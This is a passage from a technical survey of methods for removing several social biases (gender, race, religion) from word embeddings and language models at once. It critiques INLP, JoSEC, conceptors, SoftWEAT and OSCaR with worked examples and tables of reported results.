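A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to gender (two groups) and race (three groups). It compared four strategies: gender then race, race then gender, and two ways of debiasing both at once, one with separate groups for each attribute and one with combined groups. It evaluated them by INLP classifier performance, WEAT and performance on other tasks. Debiasing both attributes at once tended to give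 moderate results, while debiasing them one after the other tended to give extremely good or extremely poor results, depending on the order.

This supports the finding that order can matter, using a method without equalizing or MAC, but it doesn't show that overlapping subspaces are the cause. Classifiers trained to predict gender can use any feature that correlates with it, including features that also carry racial information, so the choice of first attribute affects which features are left for later classifiers. The extreme results could also come partly from WEAT, because its effect size is relative to the spread of the scores and can stay large even when debiasing has made all the associations small.

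### Side effects in language models

Researchers have also debiased language models for one category and measured the effect on the others. The largest of these experiments is in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* by Chand, Baca and Ferrara. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession each time, and scored each of the 160 interventions on all four categories.

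The scores come from StereoSet, a test that gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one irrelevant. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 is ideal. The coherence score is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the irrelevant one. The overall score combines them:

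$$\text{overall}=\text{coherence}\times\frac{\min(\text{stereotype},\,100-\text{stereotype})}{50}.$$

The overall score for the target category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. For the other categories, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases. Targeting race, for example, lowered the overall score by an average of 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession.

This is good evidence of side effects, but not all of them are increases in bias. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its coherence falls from 90 to 80, its overall score drops from 72 to 64. Loss of coherence also makes some improvements in bias doubtful. In one of the three runs with the largest beneficial side effects, coherence fell by more than 20%.

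Two of the four methods use projection, so they are closest to the word-embedding experiments. Chand and colleagues ran PCA on differences between phrases such as "He is" and "She is" and removed the first component from the model's activations. Removing it from one layer lowered the stereotype score for the target category in 35% of runs, and removing it from five layers did so in 42.5%. BiasEdit, which changes the model's weights, lowered the score in 72.5%.

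The poor results for projection may be due to how the researchers estimated the directions. They computed each direction from the final layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where the same bias may lie in a different direction. And if their PCA subtracted the average difference, it would have lost most of the bias. They attribute the side effects to overlapping subspaces but didn't measure any angles. Removing a direction unrelated to gender could also affect race and religion bias, so the experiment needs random directions as a control.

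*Fairness Pruning* (2026) found that switching off neurons associated with age or gender in a language model called Salamandra also changed religious bias significantly, which the paper connects to the overlap between the sets of neurons. Side effects can also appear within a category. In a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, switching off the five neurons most associated with religion reduced religious bias from 5.33% to 3.67% on questions that don't give enough information to answer, but increased it from 3.74% to 4.63% on questions that do.

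Other studies found that reducing some biases also reduced others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased three small models for gender and race only, but reports improvements for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance too. It used CrowS-Pairs, a test in which a model chooses between a more and a less stereotyped sentence, and the ideal score is 50. BERT's overall score fell from 60.48 to 51.86. TinyBERT's fell from 58.16 to 46.22, which means it chose the anti-stereotyped sentence more often than not. The paper suggests that the biases are probably correlated inside the models. But a model that chose at random would also score 50, so a move towards 50 in every category could mean that the model had become worse at telling the sentences apart.

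In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, and taught them to language models through examples, fine-tuning and instructions for revising answers. Bias fell by up to 14.8% in categories the models had not been trained on, plausibly because the techniques teach a general way of responding that a model can apply to any group. This could happen even if the categories don't share a direction, so improvement across categories is weak evidence about the angles between them.

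## Does the place where two subspaces meet hold intersectional bias?

Cheng, Kim and Liu tried to use the overlap between subspaces to address intersectional bias, whereas the studies so far treat overlap as a nuisance. Intersectional bias is bias against a combined group, such as Black women, that does not appear in either category alone. Their example is *hair weaves*, a term that people associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. They hypothesize that the subspace for this bias lies in the intersection of the single-category subspaces.

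The Black feminist scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality in 1989, arguing that the discrimination Black women face is more than the sum of racism and sexism. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes an additive model, in which disadvantages accumulate, from an interactive model, in which they combine into something new. It places most AI research closer to the additive model. Cheng, Kim and Liu's hypothesis is about the interactive model.

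### The argument from cultural context

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Cheng, Kim and Liu apply this idea to biases. They treat the words that define a category, such as *she* and *he*, as the "cultural context" for its bias. A name like *Aisha* needs both a gender and a race context, so the direction for a combined group should lie close to both the gender and race subspaces.

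Mu, Bhat and Viswanath had reasoned similarly about *typhoon*, but they built each subspace from a passage that contained the word. The defining sets for gender and race have no such common subject, and centering removes whatever the words within each set share.

The word "intersection" also means different things for people and for directions. Black women are the people who are in both the set of women and the set of Black people. But if gender runs along (1, 0) and race along (0, 1), the two lines meet only at the origin, and a word that leans both female and Black is at (1, 1), the sum of the two directions.

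### A closest direction always exists

The method of Cheng, Kim and Liu, called JoSEC (Joint and Intersectional Debiasing), needs no word lists for combined groups. If $v_{i1},\dots,v_{iK}$ are the principal components for category $i$, it looks for the unit vector $u$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u\cdot v_{ik})^2 .$$

The inner sum is the squared length of $u$'s projection onto one subspace, which is 1 if $u$ lies in the subspace and 0 if $u$ is orthogonal to it. The solution is the first principal component of all the $v_{ik}$ together. JoSEC then applies hard debiasing with $u$ as the only bias direction.

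Some unit vector always scores highest, so finding $u$ is not evidence that the subspaces meet. For two subspaces, let $p$ and $q$ be the closest unit vectors, one from each, and let $\theta_1$ be the angle between them. The highest-scoring $u$ is their bisector, $(p+q)/\lVert p+q\rVert$. Its squared projection onto each subspace is $(1+\cos\theta_1)/2$, so the maximum score is $1+\cos\theta_1$.

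| Smallest angle between the subspaces | Maximum | Angle from $u$ to each subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0° |
| 30° | 1.87 | 15° |
| 60° | 1.5 | 30° |
| 90° | 1 | Depends on which of many equally good $u$ PCA returns |

Only a value near 2 indicates a shared line. For two random planes in 50 dimensions, the value averages about 1.25 and exceeds 1.41 in 5% of cases. With three subspaces, it would have to be near 3. Cheng, Kim and Liu don't report their value, although it would have tested their hypothesis more directly than the three-dimensional drawings.

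The PCA for this step must not subtract the mean. With one gender direction $a$ and one race direction $b$, subtracting their mean leaves $(a-b)/2$ and its negative, so PCA returns the direction along which gender and race differ instead of the one they share.

### What removing the bisector does

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors, with $a$ running from men to women and $b$ from White to Black people. Removing their bisector $u=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ from $a$ gives

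$$a-(a\cdot u)\,u=a-\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A word that leaned female and had no race component now leans half as far female and also leans White. Neutral words can no longer be closer to Black women than to White men, because that contrast runs along $a+b$. But they can still be closer to White women than to Black men, by as much as before, because that contrast runs along $a-b$.

JoSEC's result is unstable when the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. At exactly 90°, every direction in the plane of $a$ and $b$ scores 1, so the one JoSEC removes depends on noise. If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ changes from 0.01 to −0.01, $u$ switches from $a+b$ to $a-b$, and the method protects the opposite pair of groups.

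### Where the bias against a combined group would lie

The average vectors for names of Black women, White women, Black men and White men can always be written as

$$v(g,r)=m+g\,a+r\,b+g\,r\,i,$$

where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $r$ is 1 for Black people and −1 for White people. Here $a$ and $b$ can have any length. Four vectors on the left determine four on the right, so the formula assumes nothing about the data.

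Averaging over race gives $m+a$ for women and $m-a$ for men, so their difference recovers $a$. Averaging over gender recovers $b$ in the same way. The interaction $i$ cancels both times. Recovering it takes all four groups:

$$i=\tfrac14\bigl[v(1,1)-v(1,-1)-v(-1,1)+v(-1,-1)\bigr].$$

If $i$ is zero, the difference between women and men is the same for Black and White people. Otherwise it is $2(a+i)$ for Black people and $2(a-i)$ for White people. The vector $i$ need not lie in the gender or race subspace. JoSEC's $u$ is built from the components of these subspaces, so it lies in their combined span. Removing $u$ therefore can't remove any part of $i$ outside that span.

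For example, let $m$, $a$, $b$ and $i$ be orthogonal and of length 1, and let a word's vector be a quarter of their sum. The word is associated with Black women and with nobody else. This table gives its dot product with each group's vector after various removals:

| Removed from the word | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ along $a+b$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
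| $u$ along $a-b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a$, $b$ and $i$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing both the gender and race directions halves the stereotype but creates an equally strong association with White men. The word becomes neutral only when $i$ is also removed.

The example also shows that "neither category alone" can't be strictly true of averages. The word's average dot product is 0.5 with women and 0 with men, so a stereotype about Black women still appears as a gender difference if the averages give Black and White women equal weight. If most of the women in a text are White, the difference becomes too small to notice. The estimated gender direction also depends on who is in the text. If the words that define gender refer only to White people, the direction is $a-i$ instead of $a$, so the gender subspace includes part of the interaction.

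### Gender directions from Black and White names

Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) measured something close to this in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. They took BERT's vectors for 13 names from each of the four groups and ran PCA on different pairs of groups. They used the first component of each PCA as a gender or race direction, with the female and Black ends positive, and derived another gender direction from the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*.

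| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Gender from pronouns and from White names | 0.501 |
| Gender from pronouns and from Black names | −0.028 |
| Gender from White names and from Black names | −0.018 |
| Race from women's names and from men's names | 0.554 |
| Gender from pronouns and race from women's names | −0.146 |
| Gender from pronouns and race from men's names | 0.036 |

The angle between the gender and race directions depends on whether men's or women's names define race. The directions are almost orthogonal with men's names, but with women's names the direction towards Black names tilts towards the male pronouns (cosine −0.146). The size of that cosine is about four times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, though uneven variance would make it less unusual.

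The gender direction computed from Black names is nearly orthogonal to the one computed from White names. If each were a difference between group means, the two would lie along $a+i$ and $a-i$, where $a$ is the average gender difference and $i$ is the interaction between gender and race. Their dot product would be $\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert i\rVert^2$, so a cosine near 0 would mean that the interaction is about as long as the average gender difference, which is very large for an interaction.

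But PCA finds the direction in which names vary most, which may not be gender. Jiang and Fellbaum report that neither of the first two components cleanly separates Black women's names from Black men's. The "gender" direction from Black names may reflect something else, such as how rare the names are. So we can't use the cosine of −0.018 to calculate the length of $i$.

A better comparison is to place all the names on the pronoun direction. White names and Black men's names lined up with the matching pronouns, but Black women's names did not lean clearly towards *she* and *her*. Jiang and Fellbaum attribute this to the model's default woman being White and its default Black person being male. Debiasing with a gender direction taken from pronouns may therefore miss much of the gender difference among Black names.

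The pattern probably isn't specific to BERT. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) compared similarities among words and found that both GloVe and BERT represent the female category as implicitly White and the Black category as implicitly masculine. He notes that an embedding can encode such differences between combined groups without encoding any complex stereotype about them.

### Detecting stereotypes of combined groups

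Guo and Caliskan (2020) also give the *hair weaves* example in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, where they looked for such stereotypes in GloVe. They scored each word by how much closer it is to Black women's names than to another group's, divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the names. A word counted as an intersectional bias if its score passed a threshold against any other group. To find the emergent biases, which the single categories don't share, they then dropped words that also passed the threshold for women against men or for African Americans against European Americans.

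The second step depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier example, the word associated only with Black women would score about 1.15 for women against men, on a scale with a maximum of 2. A threshold of 1 would discard it as an ordinary gender stereotype.

Guo and Caliskan tested both procedures on 98 words, using stereotypes that people had listed for each group in a psychological study by Ghavami and Peplau. The reported accuracies are far above the chance rates they give, but those rates are the wrong comparison. They equal the share of the 98 words that belong to the target group (14, 13, 9 and 6 words). Accuracy also counts words that the procedure correctly leaves out, so a procedure that flagged nothing would do better in every test:

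| Target | Accuracy | Reported chance rate | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, all biases | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all biases | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent biases | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, emergent biases | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

The procedures may still detect something, because Guo and Caliskan chose thresholds that balance hits against false alarms instead of maximizing accuracy. But the last test has 34 errors and only six target words, so at least 28 are false alarms. A list of emergent stereotypes with that many false alarms would be a poor basis for a bias direction.

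They also measured bias in four language models with a version of WEAT that samples each word's vectors from many sentences. Biases about groups defined by both race and gender had the largest effect sizes. But these tests compared minority women with European American men. In the formula above, the difference between Black women and White men is $2(a+b)$, which doesn't include the interaction term $i$, so an additive model also predicts a large effect when groups differ in both race and gender. A test for the interaction would have to compare the gap between Black women and Black men with the gap between White women and White men.

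### How well does adding the categories work?

Newer research compares a combined group's vector with the sum of two single-category vectors. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) studied CLIP, whose text encoder converts prompts into vectors for image generators. They added attributes such as "black", "female" or both to prompts about ten professions and averaged the resulting changes in the vectors. The sum of the race and gender vectors had a cosine above 0.87 with the measured vector for the combined group. For most groups, using the sum instead of the measured vector changed how often the generator produced the intended group by less than 3%.

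That supports a mostly additive model, but a cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30°, so the part of the combined vector that is orthogonal to the sum is about half as long as the vector itself. The cosine may also be high because the vectors share something that isn't specific to the group. Even the vectors for "male" and "female" are positively correlated, which Sambandham and Schön attribute to something they share, such as describing a human subject. Comparing the vector for Black women with the sum for White men would show how much of the similarity is specific to the group.

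*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind. It measures the bias in a language model's survey answers for people with one or two specified features. The bias for a pair of features had a cosine of 0.94 with the sum of the two single biases, while a random feature from an unrelated category reached a median of 0.84. The closer of the two single biases reached 0.96, slightly higher than the sum, but choosing the closer of the two favors this result. So the bias for a pair may come mainly from one feature, rather than from the sum of both or an interaction between them.

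Some methods can't find an interaction at all. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) gave 143 occupations a gender score and a race score in GloVe and sorted them into four quadrants. The White male quadrant held 59% of the occupations, compared with 48% in US labor statistics, and the Black female quadrant held 9%, compared with 5%. This helps show which groups dominate the text, but a word's quadrant depends only on its separate gender and race scores. Charlesworth and colleagues leave emergent stereotypes to later research.

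Adding word vectors rules out an interaction too. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) pairs every gender word with every race word and considers representing each pair by the sum of its two vectors. If the vector for Black women is *black* plus *women*, and the other three groups follow the same rule, $i$ is exactly zero. Debiasing such sums may reduce gender bias and race bias, but it can't remove a stereotype that exists only for a combination of the two categories.

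### JoSEC's results

Cheng, Kim and Liu report that JoSEC improved MAC scores in all three categories. The SUM and MEAN baselines add and average the category subspaces, respectively. The last row is from the earlier study by Cheng, Ge and Liu.

| Treatment | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 | 2.374 |
| JoSEC | 0.703 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 2.534 |
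| MEAN | 0.657 | 0.872 | 0.862 | 2.391 |
| SUM | 0.598 | 0.870 | 0.900 | 2.368 |
| All components at once | 0.794 | 0.880 | 0.930 | 2.604 |

JoSEC beat the best sequential order, which reached 2.481, but not the joint removal of all components, which the 2022 paper on JoSEC leaves out of its comparison. JoSEC achieved about 70% of joint removal's gain by removing one direction instead of six, and it didn't make race bias worse. That is a point in its favor for someone who wants to change an embedding as little as possible.

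It is harder to tell what JoSEC's single direction contains. Removing it raised the gender MAC score by 0.080, slightly more than removing both gender components did (0.072). Removing only what gender shares with race and religion shouldn't reduce gender bias more than removing the whole gender subspace. But MAC also rises if debiasing removes something that group words and stereotype words share for other reasons, such as being about people. Removing the average vector of many words for people would be a simple control.

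The test on combined groups has a similar problem. For gender and race together, JoSEC got the best MAC, ahead of a version of hard debiasing that built its subspace from the names of six combined groups. Cheng, Kim and Liu take this as a sign that lists for combined groups may be unnecessary. But they also treat the subspace built from those names as the ground truth. If it were, removing it should work best.

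The names may not isolate the interaction either. When Jiang and Fellbaum ran PCA on names from four combined groups, the first component separated the names by race and the second mostly by gender. A "ground truth" found by PCA on such names would therefore consist largely of $a$ and $b$. JoSEC's direction matched the ground truth best, but that is weak evidence that the direction contains $i$.

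The stereotype words in the test also overlap between groups. Four of the 13 words for African American women (*athletic*, *dark-skinned*, *loud* and *unintelligent*) are also on the list for African American men, and eight of the 14 for European American women are also on the list for European American men. Reducing ordinary racial stereotypes would therefore improve the score. *Hair weaves*, the example that motivates the method, is not on any of the lists.

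JoSEC changed toxicity classification about as little as sequential debiasing did. The classifier's gender bias fell by 0.05, while its racial and religious biases each rose by 0.02. The test measured gender, race and religious bias separately, so it can't show whether JoSEC helped combined groups such as Black women.

The names they published would allow a more direct test of the hypothesis. With 12 names for each group, one could compute $i$ from the four group means and measure how much of it lies in the gender subspace, in the race subspace and along $u$. Even with no real interaction, random variation among the names would give $i$ a length of about $\sigma/\sqrt{48}$, or $0.14\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a name from its group's mean. The hypothesis would have good support only if $i$ were clearly longer than that and lay mostly along $u$.

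### Why SUM and MEAN give different results

With three categories, MEAN is SUM divided by three, so both vectors span the same line. Removing either subspace should therefore give the same embeddings. But the MAC scores differ in every category, by as much as 0.059 for gender.

The likely cause is the projection formula, which is correct only for orthogonal vectors of length 1. If a single vector $b$ has length $s$, the formula subtracts $s^2$ times the correct amount. The sum of three orthogonal unit vectors has length $\sqrt3$, and their average has length $1/\sqrt3$. If a word has a component of 0.3 along that line, the formula should reduce it to 0. SUM subtracts three times the correct amount, which leaves −0.6, and MEAN subtracts a third of the correct amount, which leaves 0.2.

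The WEFE library has the same limitation, because its projection function does not rescale the components it receives. This is harmless in WEFE, since PCA returns components of length 1, but anyone who passed a sum or an average to the function would get the errors above. Cheng, Kim and Liu describe no rescaling step in their paper, and their scores for SUM and MEAN differ, as one would expect without rescaling.

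They interpret the poor results of SUM and MEAN as evidence that social biases are "non-linearly correlated". But either the failure to divide by the vector's length or the arbitrary signs of PCA components could explain much of the poor performance. JoSEC's formula avoids both problems because it squares each dot product and requires $u$ to have length 1. Its solution is still a linear combination of the same components, though. For two categories with one direction each and a positive cosine between them, $u$ is the SUM vector rescaled to length 1.

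## Can the subspaces be damped or rotated apart instead of removed?

Projection removal can delete useful information along with the bias. In an example from *OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020), a model using GloVe vectors assigned a probability of 97% to the inference from "A matriarch sold a watch" to "A woman sold a watch". After projection removal, the probability fell to 16%. Conceptors are meant to avoid such losses by shrinking the bias directions instead of deleting them. Rotation methods keep two directions at full strength and turn them until they are at right angles.

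### Conceptors

Jaeger introduced conceptors as a way to control neural networks in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014). Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, applied them to bias. If $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the vectors of a category's words, their correlation matrix is

$$R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i z_i^\top .$$

The conceptor $C$ is the matrix that reproduces these vectors as well as possible while paying a penalty for large entries. It minimizes the average of $\lVert z_i-Cz_i\rVert^2$ plus $\alpha^{-2}$ times the sum of the squared entries of $C$, and the solution is

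$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

To debias, one multiplies every word vector by NOT $C$, which is $I-C$. Along a principal direction of $R$ in which the category's words have a mean squared component of $\sigma$, this keeps the share

$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma+\alpha^{-2}} .$$

With $\alpha=2$, a direction with $\sigma=1$ keeps 20% of its length and a direction with $\sigma=0.01$ keeps 96%. The user chooses $\alpha$ instead of the number of components. As $\alpha$ grows, the method approaches projecting out the entire subspace that the word vectors span.

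NOT $C$ damps more than the bias, because Karve and colleagues use the raw word vectors, not the differences between groups. In the invented embedding, *she* is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *he* is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), so $R$ has 0.64, 0.36 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $\alpha=10$, NOT $C$ keeps 1.5% of the first coordinate, 2.7% of the second and all of the third. The first coordinate is gender, but the second is what *she* and *he* have in common. Applying NOT $C$ to *she*, *he* and *nurse* changes the cosine of *nurse* with *she* from 0.864 to 0.040, and with *he* from −0.096 to 0.017. MAC rises from 0.616 to 0.97, whereas hard debiasing lowered it to 0.52.

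### Combining categories with OR

The OR of two conceptors adds their correlation matrices. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) puts the sum, $S=R_1+R_2$, into the formula for a single conceptor:

$$C_1\vee C_2=S\,(S+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

Take the gender direction $a$ = (1, 0) and the race direction $b$ = (0.6, 0.8), with $R_1=aa^\top$ and $R_2=bb^\top$. The sum is

$$R_1+R_2=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

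Its principal directions are the bisector of $a$ and $b$, where $\sigma=1.6$, and the perpendicular to the bisector, where $\sigma=0.4$. With $\alpha=2$, negating the OR keeps 13.5% along the bisector and 38.5% across it. If $a$ and $b$ were orthogonal, it would keep 20% in every direction, so overlap makes OR shrink the shared part hardest. Here is what happens to the word (1, 1):

| Treatment, with $\alpha=2$ | Vector | Component along $a$ | Component along $b$ |
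|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Damp gender, then race | (−0.24, 0.41) | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Damp race, then gender | (0.07, 0.10) | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Damp their OR | (0.09, 0.23) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

When categories are damped one after another, the result depends on the order, as it does with removal. After the gender step, the component along $a$ is 0.2, and the race step then changes it to −0.24. The order doesn't affect OR, because $R_1+R_2$ equals $R_2+R_1$. OR also doesn't need an orthonormal basis, so it avoids the double subtraction that may have affected Cheng, Ge and Liu's joint removal.

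Combining a conceptor with itself using OR gives a stronger conceptor, because $R+R$ is $2R$. In the example, entering gender twice would lower the share kept from 20% to 11%. *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (2020) therefore proposes replacing the sum with a weighted average of the two matrices, which corresponds to pooling the data. Pooling two word lists of equal size gives $(R_1+R_2)/2$, so OR damps like the pooled conceptor with $\alpha$ about 1.4 times as large. Karve and colleagues state that OR equals the pooled conceptor in this case, but by their own formula it doesn't quite.

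That matters for one of their findings. They had three lists of gender words (pronouns and similar words, a longer list of gendered terms, and first names), and they compared pooling the lists with taking the OR of three conceptors. These are the WEAT effect sizes for career and family words with male and female names:

| Embedding | Untreated | Pooled list | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
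| word2vec | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

They conclude that OR generally works better. But OR lowered the score further in all three embeddings, to below zero in GloVe, as stronger damping would. Pooling the lists and raising $\alpha$ would be the obvious control.

Karve and colleagues tested race separately, using European-American and African-American names. The effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.69 in GloVe, but in word2vec it went from −0.27 to −0.55, so a weak reversed association became stronger. They suggest using the OR operation to combine gender with race, but their experiments combine only gender lists.

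Conceptors also have an AND operation, $(C_1^{-1}+C_2^{-1}-I)^{-1}$, which represents what two categories have in common. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) want to use this logic against intersectional bias in BERT and GPT. They describe combining the categories with AND in one passage and with OR in another. The choice makes a big difference, because if gender and race each occupy one line and the lines differ, their AND is zero and negating it changes nothing.

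A conceptor may still reach intersectional bias by another route. If a list contains equally many names of Black women, White women, Black men and White men, and each name sits at its group's mean, then in the notation used earlier for the four groups

$$R=mm^\top+aa^\top+bb^\top+ii^\top .$$

The interaction $i$ is in there, although no single-category difference contains it. So is $m$, which is what all the names share.

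### HardWEAT and SoftWEAT

In *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) compared the OR of gender, race and religion conceptors with two methods of their own.

HardWEAT takes the first principal component for each category and averages the three, giving more weight to categories with larger WEAT scores. It neutralizes words only along this average. If the three directions are orthogonal and equally weighted, a gender word at (1, 0, 0) moves to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so it keeps two thirds of its gender component and gains race and religion components. Popović and colleagues acknowledge that wide angles between the categories can cause problems. HardWEAT then spaces the centers of the groups, such as *male* and *female*, evenly around a circle and arranges each group's words on a circle around its center.

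SoftWEAT moves only the group words and their near neighbors. Suppose words for Islam are associated with unpleasant words and with several other attribute sets. SoftWEAT finds a vector $n$ orthogonal to the first principal component of each of those sets, and shifts the Islam words by

$$\lambda\,(n-\bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is their mean. With $\lambda=1$ the mean lands on $n$, and with $\lambda=0$ nothing moves. Popović and colleagues say that relationships among the shifted words stay completely the same. That is true of the differences between them but not of their cosines: shifting (1, 0) and (0, 1) by (1, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

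The table gives the average WEAT effect size for each category after debiasing for all three.

| Embedding | Category | OR of conceptors | SoftWEAT, $\lambda=0.4$ | SoftWEAT, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Gender | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| GloVe | Race | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GloVe | Religion | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| fastText | Gender | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| fastText | Race | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
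| fastText | Religion | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| word2vec | Gender | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| word2vec | Race | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| word2vec | Religion | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For religion, the untreated embeddings scored 0.77, 0.60 and 0.47, so the conceptors reduced bias considerably in GloVe but hardly at all in fastText. HardWEAT scored 0 everywhere, which is less impressive than it looks because it rearranges the same words that WEAT tests. SoftWEAT also has an advantage, since it picks whichever possible vector $n$ lowers WEAT most. Even so, in fastText a full shift left more bias than a partial one in every category. Moving words away from one attribute set can bring them closer to another.

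The damage also differed between methods. On RG65, a small test of word similarity, GloVe's agreement with human ratings fell from 76.0 to 63.4 after HardWEAT, 68.7 after the conceptors and 71.4 after SoftWEAT with $\lambda=1$. On SimVerb, which tests verbs, the conceptors raised agreement from 28.7 to 36.8, while the other two barely changed it. One explanation is that conceptors also damp a large component common to many words, which can make cosines better reflect the differences between words.

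These experiments show that OR can reduce several biases at once. But none of them compares debiasing for one category with debiasing for three, so they don't show whether adding gender makes the result for race worse, which is the interference that Cheng, Ge and Liu reported.

### Religion measured three ways

Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, tested conceptors, hard debiasing and SoftWEAT on religion alone, using words for Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They set $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The embeddings were word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet, which draws on a database of common knowledge. For both scores below, 0 is ideal.

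| Treatment | WEAT: word2vec | WEAT: GloVe | WEAT: ConceptNet | Distance of MAC from 1: word2vec | Distance of MAC from 1: GloVe | Distance of MAC from 1: ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.676 | 0.767 | 0.118 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| Conceptor | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.006 |
| SoftWEAT | 0.316 | 0.410 | 0.836 | 0.078 | 0.119 | 0.014 |

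In every embedding, hard debiasing does best on WEAT and conceptors do best on MAC. Schlender and Spanakis suspect that hard debiasing introduces new bias that only MAC detects. They recommend conceptors because that method does reasonably well on everything.

The *nurse* example suggests a simpler reason. A conceptor damps whatever the religion words share, which moves their average cosine with any other word towards 0, and MAC measures only that average. Hard debiasing removes differences between religions but leaves the average unchanged. MAC and WEAT also diverge for the untreated ConceptNet embedding, which has the best MAC of the three and the worst WEAT.

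Their third score is closer to an application. They trained a classifier to recognize negative words, applied it to the religion words and measured how unevenly its negative predictions fell across the three religions. Hard debiasing did best again. In word2vec, words for Islam were the most likely to be classified as negative before debiasing and the least likely after damping with the conceptor, so the predictions were still uneven.

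### Turning two directions apart

OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) changes word vectors only within the plane spanned by two directions that ought to be unrelated, such as gender and occupation. It leaves the other 298 dimensions of a 300-dimensional embedding unchanged.

Let $\beta$ be the angle between the directions $a$ and $b$. OSCaR leaves $a$ in place and turns $b$ by $90°-\beta$, which makes it orthogonal to $a$. Other words turn by an amount that depends on where they lie. For a word at an angle $\varphi$ from $a$, on the same side as $b$, the turn is

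$$(90°-\beta)\,\frac{\varphi}{\beta}\ \text{ if }\varphi\le\beta,\qquad (90°-\beta)\,\frac{180°-\varphi}{180°-\beta}\ \text{ if }\varphi>\beta .$$

On the other side of $a$, each word turns by the same angle as its opposite. With $a$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = (0.6, 0.8), $\beta$ is 53°. The word (1, 1) lies at 45°, so it turns by 31° and becomes (0.34, 1.37). $b$ now points along (0, 1), and the word's component along it barely changes, from 1.4 to 1.37. The word's component along $a$ falls from 1 to 0.34, because most of that component came from lying near $b$.

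Dev and colleagues compared OSCaR with three removal methods on GloVe, for gender and occupation only. They measured bias with WEAT and with the neutral sentence pairs from their earlier study of inference. They also measured how much legitimate gender information remained, using WEAT on male and female first names, which ought to differ by gender, and sentence pairs in which gender determines the answer.

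| Method | Occupation bias (WEAT) | Neutral pairs correct | Gender kept in names (WEAT) | Valid implications correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.768 | 29.6% | 1.874 | 96.7% |
| Projection of all words | 0.618 | 39.7% | 1.389 | 86.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 0.241 | 32.7% | 0.822 | 89.1% |
| INLP, 35 directions | 0.495 | 53.9% | 0.873 | 79.3% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4% | 1.543 | 91.1% |

OSCaR kept the most gender information in both tests and had the lowest WEAT. INLP was clearly better at avoiding stereotyped inferences, but it also lost the most valid ones. OSCaR's result is a good compromise, although well over half of the neutral pairs were still classified wrongly.

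### Centering and repeating

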